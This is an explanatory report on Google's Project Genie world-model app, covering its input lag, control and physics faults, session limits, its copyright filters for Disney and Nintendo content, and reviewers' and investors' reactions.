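Peters complained mainly about delay, which he found worse than the lag he sometimes gets with cloud gaming. It spoiled his driving in "Backyard Racetrack", although he enjoyed trying to stay on the road. Google Labs describes what seems to be the same world, a homemade speedway, as a test of "how tightly your car can respond to your actions". Occasionally Peters could move only the camera, not his character.

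Bellan's keys often did nothing or sent her character the wrong way. She zigzagged across a room to reach a doorway, which she compared to steering a shopping cart with a broken wheel. She is not a gamer and the keyboard layout did not come naturally to her, so some of the wrong turns may have been her own mistakes. But inexperience doesn't explain why some keypresses did nothing, and Peters, a games reporter, had trouble with the same controls.

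The table compares these faults with the known issues on Google's help page, as it stood in October 2026.

| Fault | Who met it | Google's entry | Google's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response to keys | Peters | A known delay, "being improved" | None |
| Character does not respond | Peters, Bellan | Happens occasionally in some worlds | Centre the character in an uploaded photo, or make a realistic world more game-like |
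| Character goes the wrong way | Bellan | "Character runs backwards" | Press the space bar to reset the character |
| Character passes through solid objects | Bellan | No entry of its own, only a general warning about physics | None |

### From the key to the screen

Project Genie ran on Google's servers, so every key press had to travel to a data centre and every picture had to travel back. The lag is the sum of the steps in between:

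lag = upload + wait + generation + compression + download + buffering and display

The browser sends the key press to the server over the user's Wi-Fi and the internet. When the key press arrives, the model is already generating a frame, so it can't affect the picture until the next one. Each frame can take up to 42 milliseconds to generate, so the average wait is about 21 milliseconds. The model then generates the new frame, and the server compresses it into video and sends it back. The browser may hold a few frames in reserve before displaying them, so that an uneven connection doesn't make the picture stutter.

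Google has not published a breakdown of the delay for the January app, but invented figures show how the steps add up. Suppose the network takes 25 milliseconds each way, the wait 21, generation 42, compression 10, a reserve of two frames 84, and decoding and display 15. The total is 222 milliseconds, or more than five frames, and the network accounts for less than a quarter of it.

An app can look smooth at 24 frames a second and still respond to a key press half a second late. Frame rate measures how often a new frame appears, while lag measures how long a key press takes to affect the picture.

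Delay alone could also have caused some of Bellan's zigzagging. If the lag is half a second and the user releases the turn key when a doorway is straight ahead, the character keeps turning for another 12 frames. The user then turns back and overshoots again. A key can even appear to work in reverse, because the screen is still showing the response to the previous key.

### Was it the office Wi-Fi?

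Peters suspected that his office Wi-Fi was adding to the lag, but the lag continued after he moved closer to the router. A weak signal was therefore probably not the only cause, though moving closer couldn't rule out the building's internet line or its distance from Google's servers.

His comparison with cloud gaming is more informative. A cloud game also sends key presses to a distant server and streams video back. The main difference is that a game engine, rather than an AI model, draws the frames. If Peters used the same connection for both, the extra delay probably came from Google's model or servers, but he doesn't say where he plays cloud games.

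Poor Wi-Fi may well have made Peters's sessions worse than other people's, but the best evidence that it was not the only problem comes from Google. Besides the launch-day warning from Rivas and colleagues, the app's help page mentions "a known delay (latency) between control inputs and actions" and does not attribute it to users' connections.

A bad connection can't easily explain the other faults either. When Peters could move only the camera, the arrow keys that controlled it used the same connection as the movement keys. A slow network can delay a command but would not reverse its direction. These failures more likely arose in Genie 3.

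In a conventional game, code connects each key to a movement, but in Genie 3 a key press is only one influence on the next frame. The model also has to infer which part of the picture the keys should move. Google advises putting the character in a prominent, central position, which suggests that this sometimes goes wrong. If the model treats the character as scenery, the camera can still turn while the character stays where it is.

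Link's paraglider, by contrast, opened without a command. Peters suspected that the model had learned from the many videos in which players jump and then glide. It evidently followed that pattern even without a key press.

Autoregressive generation may also explain why a character keeps running backwards. After a second of this, the most recent 24 frames all show backward movement, and the model tends to continue it. Pressing the space bar to jump would interrupt the pattern, which may be why Google recommends it, although the help page doesn't give a reason.

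### Why walls did not always stop a character

Bellan's characters walked through walls or other solid objects several times. Peters, in The Stepback, called the physics "sloppy" but gave no example.

In a game engine, a wall blocks the player because the code checks for a collision. Suppose a wall stands 10 metres along a corridor and the character is one metre wide. Before each movement, the engine calculates where the character would end up. If its centre would pass the 9.5-metre mark, where its edge touches the wall, the engine cancels the movement or cuts it short. It repeats the check every frame, so the wall holds no matter how long the player pushes against it.

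Genie 3 has no positions for the character and the wall to compare, and anything it has learned about walls comes from video. When the user holds down the forward key in front of a wall, two patterns from that video conflict. Moving forward normally brings scenery closer until it passes out of view, but people normally stop when they reach a wall. The model usually has to follow the second pattern for the world to seem solid, but no rule forces it to.

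People on video also tend to walk around obstacles, so the model's training data probably contains few examples of somebody pressing against a wall compared with somebody walking freely. Google hasn't published enough about the data for outsiders to check this.

A small error can then lead to a larger one. If one frame shows the character's shoulder inside the wall, the model has to continue from an image in which the wall didn't block the character, so the most likely next frame may show the character a little further in. The model can also generate a new room on the other side as soon as the character comes through.

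The same method produced one of Bellan's successes. Some of the objects on her desk occasionally reacted to the stuffed toy, although nobody had coded them to. She doesn't report how often objects reacted or how often walls failed, so it's unclear which was more common.

On its Genie 4 page, Google DeepMind says the newer model can generate worlds "where objects collide, water flows, and trees sway". It also lists complex interactions between users, other characters and their shared surroundings as an unsolved research problem. Google has not said how often walls in Genie 4 stop characters who walk into them.

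### Why sessions lasted 60 seconds

Peters cited both the lag and the 60-second limit as reasons the worlds were poor interactive experiences. The limit was set in the app, not the model, and the first reason Fruchter gave Bellan for it was that each session needed its own chip. Three-minute sessions would have required three times as many chips to serve the same number of sessions, or made queues much longer.

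Longer sessions may cost even more than that suggests. R&D World, a magazine for research professionals, reports that Genie 3 rereads the entire sequence of actions for every frame. If each frame also had to be compared with every earlier frame, a one-minute session would need about a million comparisons:

1,440 × 1,439 ÷ 2 = 1,036,080

If the model compares each new frame with every earlier one, a three-minute session of 4,320 frames would need about 9.3 million comparisons, nine times as many as a one-minute session. Google hasn't said that Genie 3 works exactly this way, and a model can avoid the growth by using only recent frames. The growing history could in principle also slow the controls towards the end of a one-minute session, but neither journalist mentions this.

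Peters's experience supports Fruchter's second reason, that extra time would add little to the test, since a longer session would have given Peters more time to walk around with nothing to aim for. But a minute was rather short for getting used to the controls. A user who spends the first 20 seconds adjusting to the lag has lost a third of the session, and in some worlds may never gain control.

Google's current price for developers gives a rough idea of what Genie costs to run. Google opened Genie 4 to developers on 19 November 2026, announcing it in *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026). Video with sound costs about $6.05 a minute, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026). At that rate, the $200 price of a monthly Ultra subscription would buy about 33 minutes. This is the selling price of a newer model, so it doesn't show what a Genie 3 session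 cost Google in January. Google also still limits developers to two, five or ten simultaneous sessions, depending on which of its three paid tiers they use.

### Session length and lag since January

The November 2026 update that gave Genie 3 three-minute sessions also let users link several of its worlds together, according to ifeng. Google has not said whether it has more chips to spare or has made the model cheaper to run. AlternativeTo lists real-time events in the same update, and these weaken Fruchter's second reason because they give users more to do with the extra time.

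The figures for Genie 4 are less consistent. Reports of its October preview gave about two minutes, and ifeng gives a maximum of 120 seconds for developers, but Google DeepMind's product page lists around a minute. The lower figure may be how long the model runs well rather than how long it can run, since Google tells developers that the picture is most coherent and objects persist best in the first 45 to 90 seconds. By either figure, the older model now offers longer sessions.

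Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the January app's lag. Peters and Bellan described how the controls felt, and Google's known-issues list gives no number. The only available figures are for Genie 4 and come from Google's developer guide, which ifeng cites via the technology site Unite.AI. On a fast connection, the picture responds to a key press in about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, or roughly 5 to 12 frames. A typed change to the world takes one to two seconds.

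Those figures come from a company's guidance, not an independent test, and can't be applied to Genie 3. But they suggest that lag was still noticeable, even under good conditions, ten months after Peters complained about it. The guide also warns that the controls become sluggish when a signal takes more than 150 milliseconds to travel to the server and back, and for now only data centres in the United States serve the developer version.

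Distance alone uses up much of that allowance for some users. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Sydney is about 12,000 kilometres from Los Angeles, so a round trip takes at least 120 milliseconds, plus any delay from equipment along the way. If Google also ran the January app from the United States, Peters was in the same country as the servers. A tester could measure the total delay by filming the keyboard and screen together with a phone at 240 frames a second and counting the frames between the key going down and the character moving. Measuring a cloud game on the same connection would then show how much of the delay came from Genie itself.

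## Why could testers copy Nintendo games, and what was blocked?

Testers could copy Nintendo games because the models in the January 2026 app could reproduce the look of those games and Google's content filters let most of the requests through. The filters did block Disney characters, and they began to block *Super Mario 64* before Jay Peters published his test.

### The Verge's imitations

Peters's article opens with three Nintendo imitations that he could move around in. One resembled *Super Mario 64*, a 1996 platform game. Another resembled *Metroid Prime*, a science-fiction shooter seen through the heroine's visor. Kotaku thought this imitation mixed two later games in that series. The third resembled *Breath of the Wild*, in which Link crosses a large open landscape. Peters doesn't give his prompts, so readers can't tell whether he typed the games' titles, described the games or uploaded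 pictures.

Peters did publish his prompt for *Kingdom Hearts*, a series by the Japanese company Square Enix that mixes Disney characters with figures from its own games. In the environment box, he asked for a steampunk world full of Disney characters, with Donald and Goofy as sidekicks and Jack Skellington and Cloud Strife present. In the character box, he described Sora, the hero of the series, as a teenager with spiky brown hair and a blade like a key. He didn't use Sora's name or the game's title, but the app still would not generate the world.

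Peters then replaced the remaining names with descriptions. This time the app produced a world sketch, and he recognised all five characters in it, including Sora. When he tried to turn the sketch into a world, the app blocked him.

Shortly before Peters published on 29 January, the app also stopped letting him make worlds based on *Super Mario 64*, citing the "interests of third-party content providers". He doesn't report whether he tried *Metroid Prime* or *Breath of the Wild* again after that.

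### Mermaids and ice queens

Bellan's article came out the same day, and she found that the filters were already working. She couldn't make anything resembling nudity, or any world that came close to Disney or other copyrighted material. The app even refused to generate mermaids in an underwater fantasy land and ice queens in their castles.

Disney doesn't own the idea of a mermaid or an ice queen. Hans Christian Andersen published *The Little Mermaid* in 1837 and *The Snow Queen* in 1844, and Disney based its own *The Little Mermaid* on the first and *Frozen* loosely on the second. If Google meant the filter to protect those films, it was also blocking stories that anybody may retell. The mermaids may have triggered the nudity filter instead, because artists often draw them bare-chested, but that would hardly explain the ice queens. Bellan doesn't give the wording of either prompt, and the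 refusals would be less surprising if the prompts named a film or its heroine.

### Why Disney and not Nintendo?

In December 2025, a month before Google released Project Genie, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter. According to Bellan, Disney accused Google of training AI models on its characters and of generating unauthorised content with them. ARY News' *Google blocks Disney-related prompts on Gemini and Nano Banana tools* (2026) adds that Disney accused Google of failing to use adequate technology to prevent infringement. Google therefore had a specific reason to be strict about Disney. The launch coverage mentions no such letter from Nintendo.

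This explanation fits the *Kingdom Hearts* refusal, since the first prompt contained the word "Disney" and the names of three characters from its films and cartoons. The prompt also named Cloud Strife, who belongs to Square Enix. Peters removed all the names at once, so his test doesn't show which caused the refusal. The *Super Mario 64* block shows that Google was willing to protect at least one other company's game.

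Timing could also explain part of the difference. The same tester got two different answers about *Super Mario 64* within days, so Google was evidently changing the filters that week. Bellan may have used the app after Peters made his imitations and met a stricter version, but neither journalist gives the day of each attempt. But other games still got through after launch. The user who asked for a game better than *Grand Theft Auto VI* posted the result on 31 January, and Creative Bloq's copy of the prompt names both the game and Leslie Benzies, a former producer of the series. If the user reported the prompt accurately, Google was not blocking the game's name, although it had blocked Disney names two days earlier.

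The two journalists' accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Bellan writes of "other copyrighted material", but all her examples are close to Disney films. If she never asked for Mario or Link, her results are consistent with everything Peters found.

The filters at the app's separate stages may also have checked for different things. A filter that searches the prompt for names can catch "Donald" but will miss a description of a duck in a sailor's jacket, while an image filter can recognise the duck however the user described it. Peters's second *Kingdom Hearts* attempt is consistent with the app checking the text first and the picture later. But the later check could equally have examined the prompt again or the first frames from Genie 3, and Google has not said which.

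Separate checks explain how far a request got before the app refused it, but not why the app treated the two companies differently, since Mario and Link are at least as easy to recognise as Sora. The filters must have had different rules for different characters or been more sensitive to some than to others.

Sensitivity would also help explain the mermaids. A filter that measures resemblance needs a cut-off. A low cut-off catches characters even when nobody has named them, but it also catches an ordinary queen in an ice castle. Raising it lets the queen through, along with some deliberate copies. The January results suggest a low cut-off for anything like Disney and a high one, or none, for most Nintendo games.

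Peters asked Google why he had been able to generate Nintendo characters. Diego Rivas replied that Project Genie was a research prototype "designed to follow prompts a user provides", and that Google was monitoring it closely and listening to feedback. This doesn't explain why the app followed the Nintendo prompts, because it had declined to follow the *Kingdom Hearts* ones.

### What the paraglider says about the training data

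In *Breath of the Wild*, the player jumps with one button press and opens Link's paraglider, a cloth wing, with another. Project Genie had no key for opening a glider, but the paraglider opened anyway when Peters's Link jumped.

Peters's inference that Genie 3 had learned this from gameplay videos is plausible because of what such videos leave out. A recording normally shows the screen but not the controller, so a viewer sees Link leap off a cliff and then sees the glider open, with no sign of the button press in between. A model trained on the pictures alone can learn only how often a glider follows a leap:

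P(glider | leap) = P(glider | leap, press) × P(press | leap) + P(glider | leap, no press) × P(no press | leap)

In the real game, the glider opens when the player presses the button and stays shut otherwise. The first factor is therefore 1 and the third is 0, so the expression reduces to P(press | leap), the share of leaps in which players press the button. If players press it in nine out of ten filmed leaps from a height, a model that had learned the pattern perfectly would open the glider about nine times in ten, whatever its user wanted.

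The glider is better evidence about Genie 3 than the characters' more obvious likeness. Link's face and clothes could have come from Nano Banana Pro, which drew the world sketches, or from a screenshot a user uploaded, even if Genie 3 had never processed a frame of a *Zelda* game. But a still picture doesn't show what happens after a jump, so Genie 3 had to get the movement from somewhere else.

Genie 3 may not have learned the glider from *Breath of the Wild*. In the GAMINGbible article *Legend Of Zelda*, Cawley (2026) complains that many later games copied the glider, and Genie 3 could have learned much the same pattern from footage of those games. The description that reached Genie 3 may also have mentioned gliding. Peters was surprised when the glider opened, so he presumably hadn't asked for that, but he may have asked for a hero who carried one. A fairer test would have put an invented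 hero with a folded cloth on the same cliff. If that hero's cloth stayed folded in most runs while Link's opened, the case that Genie 3 had learned the behavior from *Zelda* footage would be much stronger.

Google's statement is consistent with Peters's inference but doesn't confirm it. Rivas told him that Genie 3 was "trained primarily on publicly available data from the web". Gameplay videos on YouTube fit that description, but so does much other material, and "primarily" allows for other sources. Material can also be publicly available without its owners having agreed to its use in training.

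Journalists repeated the point with very different levels of confidence. In The Stepback, Peters wrote that his knockoffs were "seemingly" based on online videos from the training data. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) states as fact, without giving a source, that Google trained the tool on billions of hours of YouTube footage, mostly without permission. ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* instead points out that Google had not detailed its training data. Peters's wording best fits the evidence. Genie 3 very probably learned from footage of *Breath of the Wild* or games like it, but the fact that one glider opened can't show where Google got the footage or on what terms.

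Pete Lewin, a partner at the law firm Wiggin, told GamesIndustry.biz (2026) that Project Genie raised the same legal and ethical questions as AI image tools. He asked what data Google had used, where it had trained the model and whether copyright exceptions, which differ by country, permitted the training. Lewin noted that courts around the world were still testing many of these points. He did see a difference in the output, because a whole game world, unlike a character in a meme, might compete with the official product.

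### What other users copied

Subscribers began posting imitations as soon as they had access. VGC's *Google rolls out prototype of Project Genie* reported that the examples often used copyrighted characters. ScreenHub mentioned Link, Mario and Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog. The X user @minchoi, who had also tried the New Amsterdam ship in the app, made a second *Breath of the Wild* imitation. According to Cawley, it reproduced the field and mountains of Hyrule, the game's kingdom, along with Link and his glider. Creative Bloq found a first-person *Harry Potter* world and a version of *Grand Theft Auto VI* set in Greenland, both posted on 30 January.

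These clips add to the evidence from one journalist with early access. They suggest that paying users could imitate games and films from several companies after Google had blocked *Super Mario 64* for Peters. They reveal little about how the filters worked, because people rarely post videos of refusals.

Some articles made the filters sound weaker than they were. ScreenHub wrote that the app appeared to have no specific guardrails against copyrighted material, although both Peters and Bellan had run into them. *Google AI Project Genie Allows You to Create Playable Worlds From Prompts* (Phillips, 2026), on the games site IGN, lists *Kingdom Hearts* among the playable scenes that Peters made, but Peters only got as far as the sketch.

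The games press was mostly hostile. Kotaku said the imitations were illegal and treated the *Super Mario 64* message as proof that Google knew it. The message is weaker evidence than that, because a company may block a request to avoid a dispute without conceding that it would lose. No court had ruled on these worlds. Cawley, who disliked the *Zelda* clip as much as the idea behind it, was less certain about the law but hoped Nintendo would crack down.

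Creative Bloq accused Google of the familiar tactic of releasing a tool as an experiment and removing things when people complained. Both Creative Bloq and Phillips compared the launch to OpenAI's launch of Sora 2 in October 2025, which at first let users make clips of Mario, Pikachu and Darth Vader. OpenAI then promised copyright holders more control, and less than two months later Disney announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license 200 of its characters. Creative Bloq suggested that companies might even release tools this way to attract attention and deals.

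The comparison fits the *Grand Theft Auto* and *Zelda* clips better than it fits *Super Mario 64*. Google blocked *Super Mario 64* before Peters's article appeared, so public anger over the article can't have caused the block. Peters's own questions might have prompted it, but he doesn't say whether he asked them before or after the block. Google had also restricted Disney characters before the public could use the app, which suggests that it responded to legal pressure more than to bad publicity.

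### Takedowns

The reported takedowns concerned *Grand Theft Auto* more than Nintendo. The fan site GTA BOOM wrote that several Genie videos resembling the series had disappeared after "what seems to be" copyright claims from Take-Two Interactive, the parent company of the series' developer, Rockstar Games. It named the X users @minchoi and @shapeakaar among those who had shared such clips. ScreenHub also reported that copyright holders were having some clips removed, but it didn't name the companies and said many clips were still online.

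A later GTA BOOM article, about AI-made pictures of *Grand Theft Auto VI*, states outright that Take-Two issued takedowns after Project Genie launched. This is a firmer claim than the site made in its earlier article, with no sign of new information. It is believable, because Take-Two has a long record of removing fan-made modifications of its games, but neither article quotes a notice or a statement from the company.

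The notices would have been claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law. A copyright owner claims to a website that a user has posted infringing material, and the website usually removes it to keep its own protection from liability. No judge reviews the material first, so a successful takedown doesn't establish that a Genie world infringed anyone's copyright. A takedown also removes only the recording, and the user who made it could return to the app and make another unless Google had changed the filters.

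Take-Two spoke publicly about Genie on a call with investors a few days after the launch. Peters wrote in The Stepback that the company's president, Karl Slatoff, argued on the call that the tool did not threaten traditional games. Peters reported no complaint about copying.

### Disney and Nintendo after the launch

Google extended its restrictions on Disney characters to other products within two weeks. On 13 February 2026, ARY News reported that Gemini and the Nano Banana image generator now refused prompts that named Disney characters or described something similar. The Hollywood news site Deadline reported the change first, and the technology site CNET tested it. ARY News linked the change to the December letter, in which Disney accused Google of "directly exploiting Disney’s copyrights for commercial gain", but this was the outlet's interpretation, not an explanation from Google.

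The change may have affected Project Genie too, because Nano Banana Pro draws its world sketches. In January, the model drew Donald and Goofy from descriptions alone. If the February restrictions also applied inside the app, Peters's second *Kingdom Hearts* prompt would now fail at the sketch and never reach Genie 3. The restrictions address only half of Disney's complaint, because stopping a model from producing Donald Duck doesn't remove Disney's films from the data Google has already used for training.

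Nintendo's position is harder to establish. Phillips asked Nintendo for comment, and Nintendo Life wondered whether Nintendo's lawyers had contacted Google, but neither reported an answer. On 3 February, five days after the launch, Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, took questions about the company's financial results. The ten questions and answers in Nintendo's *Nine Months Financial Results Briefing for Fiscal Year Ending March 2026 (Online)* (2026) cover topics such as memory prices, console sales and the forthcoming *Zelda* film, and none mentions Genie or AI. The document is an edited summary of the main questions, though, and a company planning legal action would have little reason to announce it there.

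Nintendo had stated its general policy a few months earlier, when it denied rumours that it was lobbying the Japanese government against generative AI. PC Gamer's *Nintendo has not had any contact with the Japanese government* reports that the company promised to keep taking "necessary actions against infringement of our intellectual property rights", whether or not AI was involved. That statement didn't commit Nintendo to any particular step against Google. Nintendo could also have complained in private, and users would see the same *Super Mario 64* message whether Nintendo had asked for the block or Google had decided on it alone.

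According to Google's help page, anyone who objects to a world can use the app's "Report legal issue" option, which leads to a form shared with other Google products. The form doesn't seem to have had an entry for Project Genie, since Google tells people to choose "Other". Users can flag offensive clips through a separate menu. Both options depend on someone noticing a problem after the app has generated the world, so they don't show what the filters would block beforehand.

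Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Peters's prompts since Genie 4 reached the app in November. The new model's real-time editing complicates filtering. A user could start with an unnamed boy on a cliff, which no filter has reason to refuse, and then add the green hills, the sword and the paraglider one at a time. Checks on the first prompt and the sketch would miss this, so Google would also have to check the later instructions or the video itself. Because Genie 4 also produces sound, a world might now imitate a game's music or a character's voice as well as its appearance.

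## How did reviewers compare it with video games and video generators?

Jay Peters and Rebecca Bellan both tried Project Genie in January 2026. Peters called it much worse than a handcrafted video game, while Bellan called the demo "deeply impressive". Reviewers disagreed partly because some compared it with finished games, beside which it looked poor, and others with earlier AI-generated worlds, beside which it looked advanced. It also let users steer, unlike video generators.

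### Finished video games

In The Verge, Peters judged the app as a player would. He could do nothing in "Rollerball" except roll around, his Nintendo imitations had no scores to beat, and none of the worlds had sound. He also complained of input lag and inconsistencies.

He liked "Backyard Racetrack" a little more because it had a track to follow, though he doesn't mention lap times or opponents. Users could set themselves goals in any world, such as reaching a hilltop before the minute ran out, but the app wouldn't register whether they had succeeded.

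A real game does register it. In *Super Mario 64*, the player collects stars, and some doors open only for a player who has enough of them. The game engine stores the number of stars, adds one for each new star and applies a rule at the door:

door opens if stars collected ≥ stars required

Genie 3 stores no such number. It could draw a star and a counter, but it would have to predict the counter's digits from earlier frames, as it predicts everything else. Peters (2026) noted in *Video game company stock prices dip* that Google DeepMind researchers trained the first Genie model on more than 200,000 hours of gaming videos. Training on such videos doesn't easily solve the problem, because they show counters going up and doors opening, but a model has to work out the rule that connects them.

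Creative Bloq's writer similarly distinguished a game environment from a game, and a character users can move from one they can play. He thought Google exaggerated when it called the worlds "playable". He doubted that longer sessions would help, because a world with nothing to do in it would not hold anyone's interest past the first minute.

Peters was harsher when he returned to the subject in The Stepback in February. He wrote that the app could barely generate anything remotely interesting, and he complained that users could keep only a recording. That limit matters more to developers than to players, because a developer who liked a generated castle would have had to rebuild it from scratch.

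A video can still be useful early in a project, when a team is deciding how a place should look and a quick sketch may be enough. Peters acknowledged this use in his article on share prices, where he described even the January version as a pitch to replace work such as testing and concept building.

The column also pointed out that games have generated their own worlds for decades, from *Rogue* in 1980 to *Minecraft* today. This is called procedural generation, and it means that a program builds a place by following rules that people wrote. *Minecraft* starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed in the same version of the game produces the same landscape. The game stores any changes, so a tunnel stays where the player dug it. Its designers also decided what players could find underground and what they could make from it. Genie 3 could produce a much wider range of places from a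 sentence, but nobody had designed anything for the user to do in them.

Bellan judged the app more gently. She wanted to see a castle she had imagined as a child, and the app showed it to her. She reported plenty of faults, including controls she found very frustrating, but treated them as problems in a prototype and did not ask whether the castle could compete with a commercial game. Shlomi Fruchter of Google DeepMind encouraged this view by telling her that the app offered a glimpse of something that "can't be done in another way".

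Peters wondered whether his standards were too high for a research prototype. They were reasonable for readers deciding whether to pay for the app as entertainment, and Google's staff did not dispute the result. After speaking about Project Genie at the Game Developers Conference in March 2026, Alexandre Moufarek, its product lead at Google DeepMind, told the newsletter Game File that nobody could yet simply make a game with it (Carcasole, 2026, *We’re Not at All in a Stage Where We Can Just Make*). He hoped it would help people imagine kinds of games that would be impossible without AI, and he encouraged developers to play around with it.

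### Earlier AI-generated worlds

Peters found Project Genie better than some AI-generated worlds he had tried in 2025, though he didn't name them. Harper preferred it to the AI-generated *Doom* and *Minecraft* clones and called it "perhaps the most impressive GenAI world modeling system yet". Tyler Wilde was more cautious in PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors*. He thought the continuity in Google's examples looked more advanced than anything before it, but noted that the clips were brief and that Peters had soon found faults.

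Of these three, only Peters describes using the app. Their agreement is still believable because the earlier systems were easy to improve on. Willison had found that a *Minecraft* imitation replaced the whole world when he looked at the sky. The worst consistency faults that Peters and Bellan reported in Project Genie affected only one part of a scene.

VGC compared Project Genie with the version of *Quake 2* that Microsoft released in 2025 to demonstrate Muse, its model for generating gameplay. Many social media users disliked the *Quake 2* version, and Microsoft said it had not meant to reproduce the full experience of the original game.

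The *Quake 2* and *Doom* imitations had one advantage over Project Genie. Each copied a single game, so it included that game's enemies and weapons, even if the model soon failed to keep track of them. A Genie user could ask for a marshmallow castle or a night market, but neither came with a ready-made contest. Reviewers therefore saw progress in the variety and stability of the worlds, which did little to address Peters's complaint that there was nothing to do.

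### Sora and Veo

In his Ars Technica article *Google Project Genie lets you create interactive worlds*, Whitwam (2026) compared the app's speed with that of video generators. He wrote that Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora take a few seconds to make even a short clip, so he was impressed that Genie could feel interactive at all, although he warned readers to expect some lag.

The difference involves more than raw speed. One can measure speed as a ratio:

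speed = seconds of video produced ÷ seconds needed to produce them

Suppose a video generator takes 40 seconds to make an eight-second clip. Its speed is 0.2, so a viewer who wanted continuous video would spend most of the time waiting. A generator that makes the same clip in four seconds has a speed of 2, which is fast enough for continuous playback, but the user still can't steer. It finishes the whole clip before playback starts, so a key press one second in can't change anything for another seven seconds.

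Genie 3 only has to generate video about as fast as it plays, but it must do so in very small pieces so that each one can respond to the latest key press. It also has to show every frame immediately, so users see mistakes as they happen. A video generator can adjust the beginning of a clip to fit the end before anyone sees it, and its user can make ten clips and delete nine.

Harper also found Genie comparable to Sora but "much more interactive". The keyboard controls support that. He also cited altering worlds by prompt, but Rivas and colleagues had ruled that out for running worlds at launch, so his description fits Genie 4 better.

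Neither Harper nor Whitwam describes giving the same prompt to Genie and to a video generator, so their articles don't show which made the better picture. Sora 2 and Veo 3 could already add sound to their clips in January, while Genie 3 was silent. A video generator was probably the better choice for a film-maker who wanted a finished shot of a castle, but Genie was more useful for walking around the castle to look for a good camera angle.

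### Could AI ever match human-made games?

The full title of Peters's column says that AI can't make good game worlds yet and might never do so. His tests support the first claim. For the second, he argues that a world is only one part of a game and that games have more variables than video, so the rapid improvement in AI video may not carry over to games.

Few people in the industry would dispute that a world is only one part of a game. A good game also needs interesting things to do, along with writing, characters, art and sound that work together. Peters notes that developers can take years to get the combination right. But this argument applies only to world models on their own. Other AI systems can write dialogue, compose music and produce code, so a world model's inability to keep score doesn't prove that AI can't make a game.

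Peters is also right that games involve more possibilities than video. A clip has to look right once, in the form in which its maker publishes it. A game has to respond sensibly to whatever the player does. If a player had only four choices each second, a one-minute session could unfold in

4⁶⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁶

different ways. No tester could check them all. The same is true of conventional games, though, and developers deal with it by writing rules that apply in every case. The door in *Super Mario 64* works whichever route the player took to collect the stars. So the large number of possibilities explains why a game needs dependable rules, but it doesn't show that AI will never be able to supply them.

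The best reply to Peters is that one system can supply the rules and another the pictures. According to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), Google research director Tejas Kulkarni said at a briefing on Genie 4 that he expected more "hybrid world models". In these, Gemini would write code and text, and Genie would use them in real time to simulate what the user experiences.

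In a hybrid of this kind, ordinary code could store the number of stars. When the player reached a door, the code would check whether the player had enough stars. If so, it would record the door as open and send the world model an instruction to draw it swinging open. If the player left and came back, the code would have the model draw the door still open. The world model would no longer have to keep track of the door or count anything.

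Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, which makes the Unreal Engine, had proposed something similar in January. mobilegamer.biz's *Unity boss Bromberg moves to calm markets* quotes him as saying that world models lack memory and what memory they have is in an "inefficient and expensive format". He wanted the AI to supply broad knowledge of how things look and sound, and the engine to supply data that stays consistent. Edge's *I'd rather quit the industry than use generative AI* reports that panellists at the March conference also discussed using game engines to stop world models from losing continuity.

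Combining the systems would create new problems. The code needs the character's position, but in a generated world that position exists only in the picture. Either the engine would have to keep a simple map for the model to draw over, or another AI system would have to work out the position from the frames. The code and the picture could also be inconsistent. If the code recorded the door as closed and the model drew it open, the player would see an opening but be unable to walk through it. Kulkarni was talking about the future, so his remarks show that Google has a plan for the problem Peters raised but not that the plan works.

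AI could also make games without a world model. A reader commenting on GamingOnLinux's *Google's Project Genie experiment allows creating interactive worlds with generative AI* (2026) asked why companies didn't instead have AI design levels and missions in an existing engine, such as Godot or Unity. Carcasole reports that Unity was developing tools meant to generate entire games from prompts. Peters's tests of Genie 3 don't show how good games made without a world model might become.

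Better technology would not resolve every objection. In PC Gamer, Wilde wrote that he struggled to imagine enjoying Genie even if it worked perfectly, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*. He doubted that he would care about a story if no person had intended anything by it, and he expected to get bored of ordering new Sherlock Holmes mysteries. Creative Bloq asked whether people would want to play games that nobody else was playing. One possible answer comes from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who, according to Peters's column, envisions people making games from prompts and sharing them in their feeds. Wilde's doubt is harder to answer, but it is a matter of taste that some players may not share.

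Peters hedged his prediction with "might", which makes it hard to refute. But the evidence behind it is a silent prototype with one-minute sessions, which is much better evidence of what AI could do in January 2026 than of what it can never do. AI also wouldn't have to match the best human work to find a market. Peters himself considered AI-generated video still bad, but noted that companies had used it in Super Bowl advertisements anyway.

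### Investors and games companies

Share prices fell on Friday 30 January, the day after the launch. Reuters' *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (2026) reported the falls during afternoon trading, and Peters's article gave the closing prices. The last column below is calculated from the falls at the close.

| Company | Fall in afternoon trading | Fall at close | Rise needed to recover |
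|---|---|---|---|
| Take-Two, publisher of *Grand Theft Auto* | 10% | 7.93% | 8.6% |
| Roblox, an online gaming platform | More than 12% | 13.17% | 15.2% |
| Unity, maker of a game engine | 21% | 24.22% | 32.0% |

Nintendo Life added that Nintendo's shares fell by about 8.7% and then regained some of the loss, while other companies' shares rose a little or fluctuated. Peters wrote in his column that prices "ticked back up" over the following days. Neither gives enough figures to show how much the shares recovered. Unity's shares had lost 24% of their value, so they needed the largest rise, 32%, to return to their earlier price.

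Wilde was not sure that Google had caused the falls in share prices, and he thought they were premature if it had. Two Wall Street analysts quoted by Nintendo Life also thought the market had overreacted. Dylan Becker of William Blair called the concerns "overblown", and Robert Coolbrith of Evercore ISI thought investors were overlooking creativity and the social side of open-world games. People play games partly because their friends do, but Project Genie's worlds are private and last one minute.

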